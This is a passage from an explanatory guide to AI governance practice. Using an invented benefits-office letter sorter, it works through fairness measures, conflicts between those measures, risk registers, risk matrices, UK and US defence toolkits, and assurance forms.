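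After training, after testing and at deployment, the team must document whether the model meets the same criteria. Floridi and colleagues want these criteria fixed before any software development, so that nobody can fit them to the results. The criteria therefore work like goals at a gate. The weakness is that the organisation chooses its own values. If the benefits office declared only efficiency and innovation, its team would face few questions about language beyond a general item about testing on protected attributes.

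### Knowing when the system is out of its depth

Fairness at least suggests a comparison between groups, but some other principles don't indicate what to measure. The US Defense Department requires AI to be "governable", which includes "possessing the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". CDAO works through this phrase for a system that detects and tracks objects. To avoid bad consequences, the system needs some way to assess whether it can handle a given case competently. Engineers can address this technical need with uncertainty quantification, which estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, and out-of-distribution detection, which picks out inputs unlike those the system learned from.

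If the sorter learned from letters in English, Polish and Arabic, it will still rank a letter in Tigrinya, but the ranking will mean very little. A values goal could require the sorter to pass at least 95% of letters in unfamiliar languages to a clerk without ranking them. The team can test this with letters in languages it kept out of the training data. The team shouldn't rely only on the sorter's confidence estimates, because these can be high even when the ranking is wrong.

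CDAO says that these tools address only part of the clause. The principle also requires that people can switch the system off, so the office would need a switch, a named person with authority to use it, and enough clerks to sort the post by hand that day.

### When a measure misses its value

The accuracy goal in the table has a serious flaw. If 10 of every 1,000 English letters and 50 of every 1,000 letters in other languages are urgent, the office's 800 urgent letters a year consist of 300 in English and 500 in other languages. Suppose a sorter finds every urgent English letter, misses every urgent letter in another language and never marks a non-urgent letter as urgent. It would label all the English letters correctly and 950 of every 1,000 others, so its accuracy would be 100% for English and 95% for other languages. The gap is exactly 5 points, so the sorter would meet the goal. It would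 also clear CDDO's 92% minimum accuracy for R3 systems, while missing 500 of the 800 urgent letters.

This happens because routine letters far outnumber urgent ones. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) note in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that people seldom use equal overall accuracy as a fairness standard, since it hides which kind of mistake a system makes. A better measure for the sorter is the share of urgent letters it finds in each group. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) recommends the equivalent measure, known as equal opportunity, for detecting severe disease. A model that finds 90% of cases in one group and 60% in another leaves many more sick people undiagnosed in the second.

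The office could rewrite its goal so that the sorter must find at least 80% of urgent letters in each language group, with a gap of no more than 5 points between groups. The goal needs the minimum as well as the limit on the gap, because a sorter that found no urgent letters in any language would have no gap. The team could instead keep accuracy as the measure and use a test set in which half of each group's letters are urgent. The sorter described earlier would then score 100% and 50%.

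Urgency is harder to check because nobody can observe it directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains that people infer such concepts from something they can observe, and the two may not match. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a system that judges an employee's quality by past salary. The sorter is tested against labels that clerks gave the letters. If the clerks couldn't read Arabic and marked Arabic letters "routine", a sorter that does the same will look accurate in every test. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study in which adjusted hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, while data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

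The office can respond by checking the labels. Caseworkers and translators could relabel a sample of letters without seeing the old labels. The team could also translate urgent English letters into other languages and see whether the sorter still flags them. This second check approximates counterfactual fairness, the idea that a decision should stay the same if the person belonged to a different group. *I think this is fair* (2025) studied how people without technical expertise judge the fairness of credit decisions. Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times against 20 for equal opportunity, and most of them used different measures for different features.

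Even a good score for the model may not show who benefits. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) raises this doubt about disparity measures in general. The sorter might flag an Arabic letter at once, but the letter could then wait a week for a translator. The office should therefore also measure how many days pass before someone acts on an urgent letter in each language. Only the pilot can supply these figures, so the test before the pilot has to rely on the share of urgent letters found.

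### When goals conflict

Suppose the team has two versions of the sorter and tests both on 1,000 letters from each group.

| | Version A, English | Version A, other languages | Version B, English | Version B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters found | 8 of 10 | 10 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Routine letters flagged by mistake | 48 of 990 | 10 of 950 | 99 of 990 | 95 of 950 |
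| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.8% | 1.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged letters that are urgent | 14% | 50% | 7% | 30% |

Version A is equally accurate in both groups, but its false-alarm rates differ widely between them and it finds only a fifth of the urgent letters in other languages. Version B has the same false-alarm rate in each group and finds the same share of urgent letters. Over a year, A would find 340 of the 800 urgent letters, while B would find 640 but raise about ten more false alarms each working day. Yet A meets CDDO's 92% minimum for accuracy and B does not.

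Version B is also unfair by at least one measure, the share of flagged letters that are really urgent. That share is 30% for letters in other languages but only 7% for English letters, so clerks may learn to ignore flags on English letters. The share equals *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*), where *p* is the share of a group's letters that are urgent, *T* is the share of urgent letters the sorter finds, and *F* is its false-alarm rate. If *T* and *F* are the same for both groups, the two groups' shares can match only if *p* is also the same or the sorter raises no false alarms.

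Berk and colleagues explain that when an outcome is more common in one group than another and prediction is imperfect, no system can have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions across the groups. They illustrate this with invented figures for people on parole. The system wrongly labels 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed, among both women and men. But a larger share of the men fail, so 57% of the men it predicts will succeed actually fail, compared with 40% of the women. Retuning the system can make those predictions equally reliable, but it then misses 20% of the men who fail and 40% of the women who fail.

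The same conflict arose over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that COMPAS failed ProPublica's test of equal false-alarm rates, but that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning a given score corresponded to about the same risk in each. Flagging an equal share of each group would not have resolved the conflict, because *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that equal average scores also conflict with calibration when the groups' underlying rates differ.

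The choice of which measure takes priority should depend on the harm each mistake causes, because mathematics can't settle it. A false alarm about reoffending may keep someone in prison, so equal false-alarm rates matter a great deal in those predictions. At the benefits office, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time, while a missed letter may cause a tenant to lose their home. The office should therefore prioritise the share of urgent letters found and accept some inequality in how often a flag is right.

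Values can also conflict. To test for fairness, the team might want to record each writer's nationality, which intrudes on privacy. Van de Poel describes several ways to handle such conflicts. A team can put all the values on one scale and look for the best total, or set a minimum for each and accept any design that meets them all. It can also look for another way to specify a value. For example, the office could group letters by language, which is visible on the page, instead of recording nationality.

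Sometimes a new design removes the conflict. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* retells Van de Poel's example of the Oosterschelde, a Dutch estuary that engineers first planned to close with a dam. Fishermen and environmental groups objected that this would destroy the saltwater ecosystem, so the engineers built a barrier that closes only in severe weather. Similarly, the office might have clerks read all the letters that aren't in English, about 40 a day, and use the sorter only for those in English.

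### Who may settle a conflict

A developer can change the balance between missed letters and false alarms by changing one number in the sorter's settings. This has a moral effect, so the developer should not do it alone. Under IEEE 7000, executives and representatives of the people affected rank the values, and the executives must be able to accept personal responsibility for the ranking. The law limits their choice. Even if the fashion shop's customers care more about help than privacy, the shop has to protect their data.

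British guidance spreads the authority over several levels. The government's *AI governance* guidance calls for an AI governance board, or for AI experts on an existing board, and makes an ethics committee optional. In CDDO's model, the senior responsible owner is accountable for the decision to go live, a departmental board makes the decisions at gates, and only the central AI Governance Board can relax the minimum scores. So even if the senior responsible owner preferred Version B, which finds almost twice as many urgent letters, they couldn't launch it without the central board's approval. This is slow, but it prevents a project from lowering its own standard a week before launch. It also gives the central board a reason to ask whether overall accuracy is the right measure for rare events.

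Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful groups and neglect those of marginalised people. At the office, managers and suppliers will attend every meeting, while a parent with no money for food probably won't attend any. An advice charity could speak for such people, and the office could treat its strong objection as a reason to drop a feature. Participants can agree on a goal without sharing a moral theory. The charity may want urgent letters found because people have rights, and the finance team because emergency housing is expensive, but both can accept the same 80% target.

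The team then records the choice, in the process log if it follows the Turing Institute or in the Value Register if it follows IEEE 7000. *capAI* requires teams to state every trade-off explicitly. A useful entry for the sorter would record that the senior responsible owner preferred Version B because a missed eviction notice does more harm than ten extra false alarms a day. It would include both versions' results, the objection from the head of the post room to the extra reading, and the central board's permission to go below 92%. It would also set a date for reconsidering the choice, and require an earlier review if the share of urgent letters in either language group changes sharply, since the comparison between the two versions depends on that share.

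## How the risk register follows a system

Version B, the sorter the office chose, still misses 160 of the 800 urgent letters a year. Somebody has to deal with those letters and check later whether the number has fallen. The office keeps track of this in the risk register.

### One entry, field by field

A register is usually a spreadsheet with a row for each risk. The columns differ between schemes. When the office has improved Version B and asks to go live, a complete row for the sorter might look like this.

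| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The scanner garbles handwriting, and the old labels mark some urgent handwritten letters as routine |
| Event | The sorter marks an urgent letter as routine |
| Who is harmed | The writer and their household |
| Likelihood | 5% of urgent letters, or 40 a year |
| Impact | Help comes days late, and at worst the household loses its home |
| Control | Clerks skim every unflagged letter by the evening |
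| Residual risk | About four urgent letters a year get past both the sorter and the clerks |
| Owner | Head of the post room |
| Review date | Six months after launch, or earlier if the sorter or the staffing changes |
| Status | Open, with the residual risk accepted by the senior responsible owner |

The cause and the event need separate fields because each cause has its own remedy. A better scanner, for example, won't correct the old labels. The event also differs from the harm, since a missed letter does little damage if a clerk reads it the same evening.

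*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes splitting a risk into steps in this way, with assessors estimating each step in turn and writing down their reasoning. Here, the sorter misses 5% of 800 urgent letters and the clerks miss 10% of those, which leaves four that both miss. The 10% has to be measured on letters that the sorter missed, not on ordinary post, because bad handwriting is hard for clerks as well as scanners to read. A skim that catches nine in ten urgent letters overall may catch far fewer of these.

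### The same entry at four gates

Suppose the office holds four gates: before the sorter is built, before the pilot, before live operation, and when management proposes to end the evening skim and halve the post room staff. The test results are invented, and we assume the tests were large enough to support them.

| Gate | New evidence | Urgent letters the sorter misses in a year | Control in the next stage | Urgent letters that get past the control |
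|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | Caseworkers relabel a sample of old letters and find urgent ones marked "routine" | Unknown | None yet | Unknown |
| Before the pilot | Version B's results on old letters | 160 | Clerks read everything, as they do now | None, though some wait as long as they do today |
| Before live operation | Results on real post, after retraining on corrected labels | 40 | Evening skim | 4 |
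| Before the skim ends | Results for a newer version, and the staffing plan | 8 | None | 8 |

At the first gate the entry contains no numbers, but it shows the team that it must correct the labels before training anything. At the second gate the entry includes a count of missed letters. The count is high, but the pilot can go ahead because clerks still read every letter. By the third gate the sorter misses a quarter as many letters as before, and the pilot has shown how many of those the skim catches.

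At the fourth gate, the sorter misses 1% of urgent letters instead of 5%, so its test report shows a large improvement. But nobody skims the pile any more, so all eight urgent letters it misses each year wait, perhaps for three weeks. The residual risk has doubled even though the sorter is more accurate. If the office kept the skim, and it still caught nine in ten of the missed letters, fewer than one urgent letter a year would get past both the sorter and the skim.

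CDDO's table of ways an AI service can fail follows a similar progression. For wrong or misleading output, the team identifies the kinds of failure in the pilot, tests representative cases in the managed beta, and monitors accuracy and incidents from then on. These steps cover the sorter well but not the skim, so the register needs a field for the control as well as one for the model's error rate.

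### The UK AI Risk Management Toolkit

British departments have had official guidance on keeping such a register since September 2026. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) applies the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on risk, to AI projects. It contains a guide, a set of "critical questions", a workbook for recording risks and a dashboard that summarises them.

The questions fall into nine categories: financial, legal and regulatory compliance, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and governance, contestability and redress, technical robustness, security, and people and the environment. A team works through them and records any risks it finds. Some suit the sorter very well, such as what the team will do if the model gives worse results for a particular group, and whether the people who check its output have the expertise to do so. But there are well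 over a hundred questions, and many repeat across categories, so a small team will probably skim them.

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* offers the workbook as a downloadable spreadsheet. A department may keep its existing register instead if it tracks risks, mitigations and owners. The guidance recommends a team of data specialists, lawyers, security staff, people who know the service and end users, ideally led by an "AI governance officer". It also encourages departments to share a log of their AI risks with the centre of government, which can then study the causes of common risks.

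For each risk, the team chooses whether to avoid, limit, transfer or accept it. Transferring a risk needs care. One suggested treatment for poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on the output at their own risk. At the benefits office, this would shift the blame to a clerk, and the tenant would still face eviction. A more useful suggestion, which the guidance says teams often overlook, is to plan a quick response for when the risk occurs. The office could name someone to arrange an emergency payment on the day a missed letter turns up.

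### Likelihood times impact

The toolkit scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, and the workbook multiplies the two. The result lies between 1 and 25. Many organisations show such scores on a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. The toolkit's bands include these:

| Score | Likelihood | Delay for service users | Cost to citizens | Financial loss to the organisation |
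|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under 1 hour | Under £1,000 | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | 1–4 hours | £1,000–£5,000 | £10,000–£50,000 |
| 3 | 20–50% | 4–8 hours | £5,000–£20,000 | £50,000–£200,000 |
| 4 | 50–80% | 8–24 hours | £20,000–£100,000 | £200,000–£1 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over 24 hours | Over £100,000 | Over £1 million |

When a risk has several outcomes, the team weights them or takes the highest score. An eviction notice that waits two days scores 5 for delay, which the toolkit calls "catastrophic". A change of address that waits two days also scores 5, as will nearly everything at an office that takes days to open its post. But a delay that costs a family £900 scores 1 for cost, or "negligible", even if the family has no money for food.

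Likelihood is also hard to rate, because the bands use percentages without defining what they measure. Suppose the office rates the chance that the sorter misses at least one urgent letter this year. Even at a miss rate of 1%, that chance is above 99.9%. The risk therefore gets a 5 for likelihood and a 5 for impact whether the sorter misses 160, 40 or 8 letters, and the score is 25 at three gates in a row. The score stays at 25 even with the skim, because four letters a year still get through on average, which makes at least one miss almost certain.

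The office could instead rate the share of urgent letters that the sorter misses. Then 5% (40 letters) scores 2 and 1% (8 letters) scores 1, so the two at least get different scores. But 15% (120 letters) also scores 2, and 4% (32 letters) also scores 1. A team could therefore cut the number of missed letters from 120 to 40, or from 32 to 8, without changing the score in the register. Both readings of the scale are defensible, but they rate the same sorter at opposite ends of it.

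*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

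Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would be a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

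The British scale can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 45% chance of losing £180,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9, and a 55% chance of losing £60,000 scores 4 × 3 = 12, but the average loss is £81,000 in the first case and £33,000 in the second.

Krisper attributes part of the problem to multiplying scores that are only ranks. Ranks show which of two things is larger but not by how much, so their product has no clear meaning. More elaborate formulas have the same difficulty. One AI company rates hazards from 1 to 64 by combining frequency, duration, speed of onset, detectability and predictability, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear how the company scores each part. Krisper also questions whether a hazard becomes less severe just because people can detect it. Detection does reduce severity if somebody acts in time, but the register should then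 name that person.

Matrices are also used to explain risks to people who did not rate them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments on this use, with 2,699 participants. In them, a matrix was not always better than a short text. People understood a matrix better when its labels rose as steeply as the quantities they represented, for instance 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The British bands for financial loss rise four- or fivefold at each step, but their labels run from 1 to 5, so a million-pound loss can look only slightly worse than a £200,000 one.

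Krisper would abandon matrices and estimate ranges and probabilities for every risk. That seems too much to ask of a benefits office, which has no data on how likely its supplier is to go bankrupt. A rough score is good enough for deciding which of 60 entries to discuss first. But where the office can count, it should write the count in the register, because 40 a year and 8 a year can both score 25.

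### Risk appetite and triggers for a pause

Whether a count of 40 is acceptable depends on how much risk the organisation has decided to take, known as its risk appetite. The toolkit has five levels of appetite (averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager) and recommends that a department's board approve a level for each category. It calls this the hardest part of managing risk.

CDDO's operating model specifies the levels for all of government. It adds a limit for each category and an event that should pause the service.

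| Category | Appetite | Not acceptable | Pause if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Open | The project is not solvent without an AI subsidy | Running costs exceed 1.5 times the business case |
| Legal | Minimal | An unresolved legal challenge is reasonably likely | A privacy or equality finding above "low" remains unfixed |
| Transparency | Cautious | Users cannot tell that they are using AI | The public record is missing or out of date (R2 and above) |
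| Fairness | Minimal | The accuracy gap between groups exceeds the tier's limit | The gap widens over two monitoring cycles |
| Accountability | Cautious | There is no senior responsible owner or decision log | The owner changes without a handover within 10 working days |
| Redress | Cautious | There is no channel for redress | More than 5% of cases miss the promised standard |
| Technical robustness | Open | Accuracy is below the tier's floor | A drift alert lasts more than one cycle without action |
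| Security | Averse | The system is exposed to data theft or to malicious instructions hidden in its input | A most-serious incident occurs, or a known vulnerability affects the model |
| People and environment | Minimal | Foreseeable harm to a vulnerable group has no safeguard | A safeguarding incident occurs, or the service exceeds its sustainability budget |

Triggers written in advance are useful because a team that has just launched a service will rarely want to pause it. But some of these triggers would work badly for the sorter. If every missed letter from a family in danger counts as a safeguarding incident, a sorter that misses 40 urgent letters a year could be out of use within weeks of launch. The redress trigger might never operate, because a tenant whose letter went to the bottom of the pile doesn't know that a sorter put it there and so has no reason to complain about the sorter.

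The choice of category matters too. Missed letters could go under technical robustness, where the appetite is open, or under people and the environment, where it is minimal. A team that wants to pass the gate easily will prefer the first. The toolkit's definitions are also sometimes unclear. Read literally, those for people and the environment could let a department with an "averse" appetite take more risk than one with a "minimal" appetite, because "averse" rules out projects with a high chance of harm, while "minimal" allows only those with a low chance.

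The office would do better to base its trigger on the number of urgent letters that wait more than a day. It might accept up to ten a year and pause the sorter if there are three in one month. If four are expected in a year, chance alone would produce three in a month only about once in 200 months, so a pause would strongly suggest a real cause.

### Who may accept a residual risk

Accepting a risk means deciding to do nothing more about it. Under the toolkit, this is appropriate only when the risk is within the organisation's tolerance. Managing a risk and accepting it are therefore separate jobs. The head of the post room owns the entry and can decide who does the evening skim, but should not decide that four late letters a year are tolerable.

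In CDDO's model, the senior responsible owner makes that decision and is accountable for going live, but must stay within the board's risk appetite. If the board had set a limit of two late letters a year, the owner would have to improve the sorter or the skim, or ask the board to change the limit.

The US Defense Department (DoD) separates the roles in a similar way. Its *RAI Toolkit* asks the project to describe its discussions with the official who must authorise the system. It also asks for the residual risk after each mitigation, the people responsible, and any links between one system's risks and another's. Such links are easy to miss. For example, if the sorter and the office's phone line depend on the same supplier, a single failure could block the tenant's letter and phone call on the same day.

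People can also accept a risk without noticing. A manager who halves the post room staff has accepted eight late letters a year instead of four, even if the change appears only in a budget. The register can prevent this if it lists the skim as a control and requires the senior responsible owner to sign off before anyone removes it.

### Statements of Concern

The DoD toolkit also has a lighter tool, the Statement of Concern, which can be as short as one or two sentences. For each statement, the team estimates the impact and likelihood, decides how to track the priority, proposes mitigations and starts planning how to measure progress. DoD's *Appendix 4. Statements of Concern Worksheet* describes the statements as "the thread that runs through each stage". The team reassesses them in the third stage, before development begins, and DoD's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* includes a question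 about who is responsible for tracking their progress.

For the sorter, a statement might read, "Urgent letters in poor handwriting may go to the bottom of the pile." Unlike most register entries, a statement can also record an opportunity. For example, the flags might show a rise in eviction letters from one town, and the office could warn the housing department. A register that lists only what could go wrong has no row for this idea, which would probably be lost when the person who had it changed jobs.

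Short notes can be too vague to act on. Most of the entries in DoD's *Examples of Statements of Concern* pair a worry with possible mitigations but give no rating or owner. Some are still practical, such as the entry on users adapting a system to new purposes, which suggests naming people to monitor its uses and assess each adaptation. Others would be hard to close. One states only that the system poses risks to people from vulnerable populations, and its mitigation is to avoid oversampling them in a way that disadvantages them. The sorter has the opposite problem, because its data include too few of their letters.

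The format doesn't require anyone outside the team to read the statements. In *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, Brooks described a dashboard for monitoring risks across many programmes, but it needed further development at the time. Reviewers at the benefits office could make sure the statements are read by asking at each gate which ones have changed since the previous gate, and why.

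### Stale entries and missing ones

Registers easily go out of date because nothing stops working when they do. The British toolkit warns that an AI system has no "final version" and suggests reassessing risks after early releases and whenever the model changes. The DoD toolkit calls for reassessment on a regular schedule. The scoring may also be part of the problem. *CORTEX* (2025) argues that current methods treat AI risk as static even though AI systems respond to changes in their surroundings.

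A control that no longer exists is harder to spot than an overdue review date, and more dangerous, because the residual risk is still calculated as if the control were in place. If the clerks stop skimming in December, when the post is heavy, the register will still show four late letters a year when the true figure is 40. A reviewer can check this in a minute by asking who did the skim yesterday.

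Other risks never enter the register. The British toolkit defines a risk as a possible future event that affects "your objectives". If the office's objective is to sort post faster, the team will think at once of delays and cost overruns, which it would have to explain to its managers. It may overlook harms to people outside the team, such as eviction. The toolkit does ask how the project will protect vulnerable users, but its definition of risk draws attention to the office's own objectives. The *AI and data protection risk toolkit* from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, starts instead from risks to individuals' rights and freedoms. Another British guide, *A human centred approach to scaling and de risking AI tools*, adds a "Hidden Risks Register" to help with cultural, organisational and human factors. One such risk at the office is that clerks come to trust the flags and skim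 the unflagged letters.

Two public records from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) show how much a list of risks can leave out. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that reads about 2 million messages a month from people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and flags those that suggest a risk of harm. In 2024 the tool found 79.7% of the urgent messages, almost the same rate as Version B. The record lists two risks, incorrect flags and non-standard spelling. According to the record, staff answer every message, whether or not the tool flags it.

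A third risk appears under another heading. The tool learned from messages that staff had flagged, but staff had looked only at messages containing particular key words. Some urgent messages without those words therefore count as non-urgent in the data, and the tool may actually find less than 79.7% of urgent messages. This risk falls on people who describe an emergency in unusual words.

DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* is closer still to the invented sorter. The system reads about 25,000 scanned documents a day and picks out people who may need urgent help, for example because they mention suicide. The entry under risks in the published record is "no key risk was identified at any stage". DWP may well keep a fuller register internally. Its ordinary casework also continues alongside the tool, so a letter that the scanner misses should still reach a member of staff. That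 casework is a control, but the published record doesn't name the risk it controls, which is that the scanner misses a letter from someone in danger and nobody reads it in time.

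## The forms that record the evidence

Officials tend to answer only the questions on a form. DWP could record under the heading "risks" that it had found no key risk in its scanner. That would have been harder to write if the form had included a question about what happens to people whose letters the scanner misses. The choice of questions therefore matters, and so does the way the completed forms fit together, because reviewers have to judge the whole system from them.

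### Five kinds of form

An impact assessment records whom a system might help or harm. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), a team lists the people affected by each intended use and the possible benefits and harms for each group. The team also describes predictable failures, including misses and false alarms, and any uses the system was not designed or tested for.

One question in Microsoft's assessment offers five descriptions of people's role in using the system. While clerks skim the unflagged letters each evening, the benefits office could choose the description that says people check the output and can step in. If the office ended the skim, it would have to choose one that says the system does most of the work alone. Microsoft asks teams to update the assessment at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. Ending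 the skim would not by itself require an update, so the old answer could remain for months.

A model card describes a model for people who did not build it. AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, lists what such a card or similar report should include: accuracy, confidence scores, intended uses, limitations, a risk assessment, red-teaming results and the origin of the training data. The sorter's card would include the share of urgent letters the sorter finds in each language and a warning that its ranking of a letter in Tigrinya means very little.

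A data sheet describes the data behind the model. The Alan Turing Institute's workbook includes one, called a "data factsheet". For the sorter, it would record how many old letters the team used, their years and languages, who labelled them, and what caseworkers found when they relabelled a sample. Without that last entry, another team could reuse the old labels for a different system and repeat the clerks' mistakes.

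An evidence tracker is an index to all the other documents. Each row pairs a claim with the place where a reviewer can find its evidence. CDDO's tracker has five columns, and the first refers to one of the 14 points in the government's standard for digital services. A row for the sorter might look like this just before live operation.

| Standard area | Claim | Evidence location | Owner | Rating |
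|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Define success | The sorter finds at least 80% of urgent letters in each language group, with a gap of no more than 5 points | Evidence pack, pilot test report, results by language, sorter release 7 | Head of the post room | Amber |

Suppose the sorter found 96% of urgent English letters in the pilot and 94% of those in other languages. That meets the goal, but the office has since replaced the scanner, which may change what the sorter can read, so the claim stays amber until the team repeats the test. The row has to name the release because a reviewer can't otherwise tell whether the report describes the sorter the office wants to launch.

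CDDO's tracker has no columns for the reason behind a rating or its date. CDDO should add both, because a rating recorded only as a colour is easy to improve. In Australia's Gateway reviews, red ratings disappeared after the finance department changed what the colours meant.

A decision log records what the reviewers decided at each gate and why. If they let the sorter go live on condition that the skim continues, the log should contain that condition and the name of the person who can lift it. A manager who later wants to save money on the post room can see that the skim was a condition of the approval.

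CDDO calls its eight templates the minimum evidence pack for any AI service. They include a model card, a tracker, a decision log and an incident report, but no data sheet. The sorter's most serious early problem, the wrong labels, therefore has no template of its own. CDDO introduces the tracker only at beta, although the office would have its first important evidence before it built anything. Starting the tracker at the first gate would take very little extra work.

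All these forms lose much of their value if people answer with a bare "yes". Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, warn that yes/no questions can foster a "checkbox mentality" and say that answers need evidence. AI Verify puts a box for elaboration beside each tick, and CDDO grades answers on a four-point scale where bare assertions score lowest.

### The 146 questions of the UK questionnaire

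The AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3, which CDDO hosts, brings together the Home Office's approach to assurance. It has 146 questions, of which 47 apply to every system, 95 to high-risk systems and 4 to generative AI. The sorter's team would have to answer 142 of them if the sorter counts as high-risk.

Of the 146 questions, 87 belong to planning and design, 20 to development, 17 to testing, 11 to deployment and 11 to monitoring and maintenance. A team therefore answers about 60% of them before it builds anything, and only 15% concern deployment or later stages.

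The questionnaire's table of topics by stage confirms that all ten questions on value alignment fall in planning, because the other topics would supply at most 81 of the 87 planning questions even if they all started there. The same reasoning places all 12 questions on risk classification in planning. Fairness is covered better, with five questions in planning and three in later stages.

Suppose people who write to the office say they most want to know that somebody has read their letter. The team would record this under value alignment during planning, but nothing under that heading would later prompt anyone to check whether the office sends an acknowledgement. Values that have their own heading, such as fairness, are more likely to be checked later. The position of the risk questions also matters. If the office halves its post room staff a year after launch, the sorter may belong in a higher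 tier, but the team will have answered all the questions about classifying risk long before.

CDDO describes the concentration of questions in planning as expected for an upfront framework, and there are good reasons for it. Mistakes are easier to fix at that stage, and a count of questions understates the later work if the team answers the later ones more than once. A team that answered the 11 monitoring questions every quarter would give 88 answers in two years, about as many as in planning. But repetition helps only with the subjects those 11 questions cover.

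CDDO's *Service Assessment Questions*, a separate bank of 272 prompts for assessors, is spread more evenly across the phases. It has 64 prompts for alpha, 53 for beta and 49 for live services, plus 106 for a technical call beforehand. But only 45 of the 272 are specific to AI.

The imbalance is common elsewhere. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026) compares four frameworks that British departments use, including the EU's AI Act and the US standards agency's risk framework. It finds that they overlap heavily on the period before launch, mostly give little guidance on the switch to live service, and leave unclear how departments should learn from experience. One person did all the coding, so the comparison is one careful reader's interpretation.

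The office could correct the imbalance by asking about each value again at later stages. In testing, the team would ask whether anyone had measured it. At deployment it would ask who can act if the measure fails, and in monitoring whether the figures still hold. Three follow-ups for each of the ten questions would add 30 to an already long list, so the office should probably drop some others. When Lee and colleagues tried out their bank of 293 questions on eight AI projects, they chose three to five for each ethics principle and asked them in interviews of up to an hour and a half. An interviewer can also follow up a vague answer, which isn't possible with a form.

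### The Australian defence method and Athena AI

Another way to limit the paperwork is to give every project short forms and reserve the long one for risky projects. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for the Australian military. The report's three tools came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with 104 people from 45 organisations. The report does not represent an official position.

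The first tool is a checklist with six items. A team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how the AI works with human operators and resists misuse, and which ethical framework applies. The team also brings in experts and tests the system with suitable methods. Most items need a written explanation rather than a tick.

The second tool, the risk matrix, is a table of tasks rather than a coloured grid. Each row lists an activity, the ethical issue, the risk, the planned actions, a timeline, the outcome, the person responsible and the status. In the worked example, the issue is unjust bias, the risk is "High", the action is to evaluate the bias and reduce it, and the status is "50% complete". That status shows how much of the work the team has done, not how much bias remains, which a reviewer needs to know. The risk column also covers the danger to the project's objectives,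 and the example's outcome is a lower risk to the project through, for instance, more support from stakeholders. A benefits office that copied this example could record progress on bias without counting the urgent Arabic letters that its sorter missed.

The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for projects whose ethical risk exceeds a level that Devitt and colleagues do not specify. The contractor has to name the design milestones at which it will run legal and ethical tests, explain how it will supervise subcontractors, and describe how it will answer five questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, why they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions. The plan would also inform the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. The published version is a draft example, not an official Defence document.

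*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a case study of the same name by Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), reports how the approach worked on Athena AI. This system alerts its operator when it identifies people or objects that soldiers may not attack, such as civilians, the wounded, people who are surrendering and buildings with protected symbols. The team began with scenarios from a former military lawyer. Workshops with philosophers, lawyers and other experts then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the system's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers.

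The team also kept a risk matrix. At every milestone, they checked whether they had reduced each risk, removed it through a design choice, or still needed to watch it. According to Roberson and colleagues, the team can trace every neural network in the system back to its training data, its settings, its results on unseen footage and the requirements it had to pass. With records this detailed, a reviewer could answer most questions about the tracker row above.

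The account comes from people with a stake in the result. Bornstein worked for the company that makes Athena AI, and two other authors, Scholz and Devitt, had also written the method. Some of the method's tools came from the Athena project, so the project isn't an independent test of them. Roberson and colleagues describe the main testing as future work and give no error rates. Their report is decent evidence that a small company can keep such forms up to date for several years. Only the tests could show whether the forms made the system less likely to mistake a civilian for a target.

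### A small assurance case for the sorter

Forms like these collect evidence but leave reviewers to work out what it shows. An assurance case includes that reasoning. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an assurance case as a structured argument built from a hierarchy of claims, with the most important claim at the top and evidence supporting the lowest ones. Engineers have long used assurance cases for systems that can kill people, and regulators in some industries encourage them. A very small one for the sorter could look like this.

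| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | On average, no more than ten urgent letters a year wait more than a day because of the sorter |
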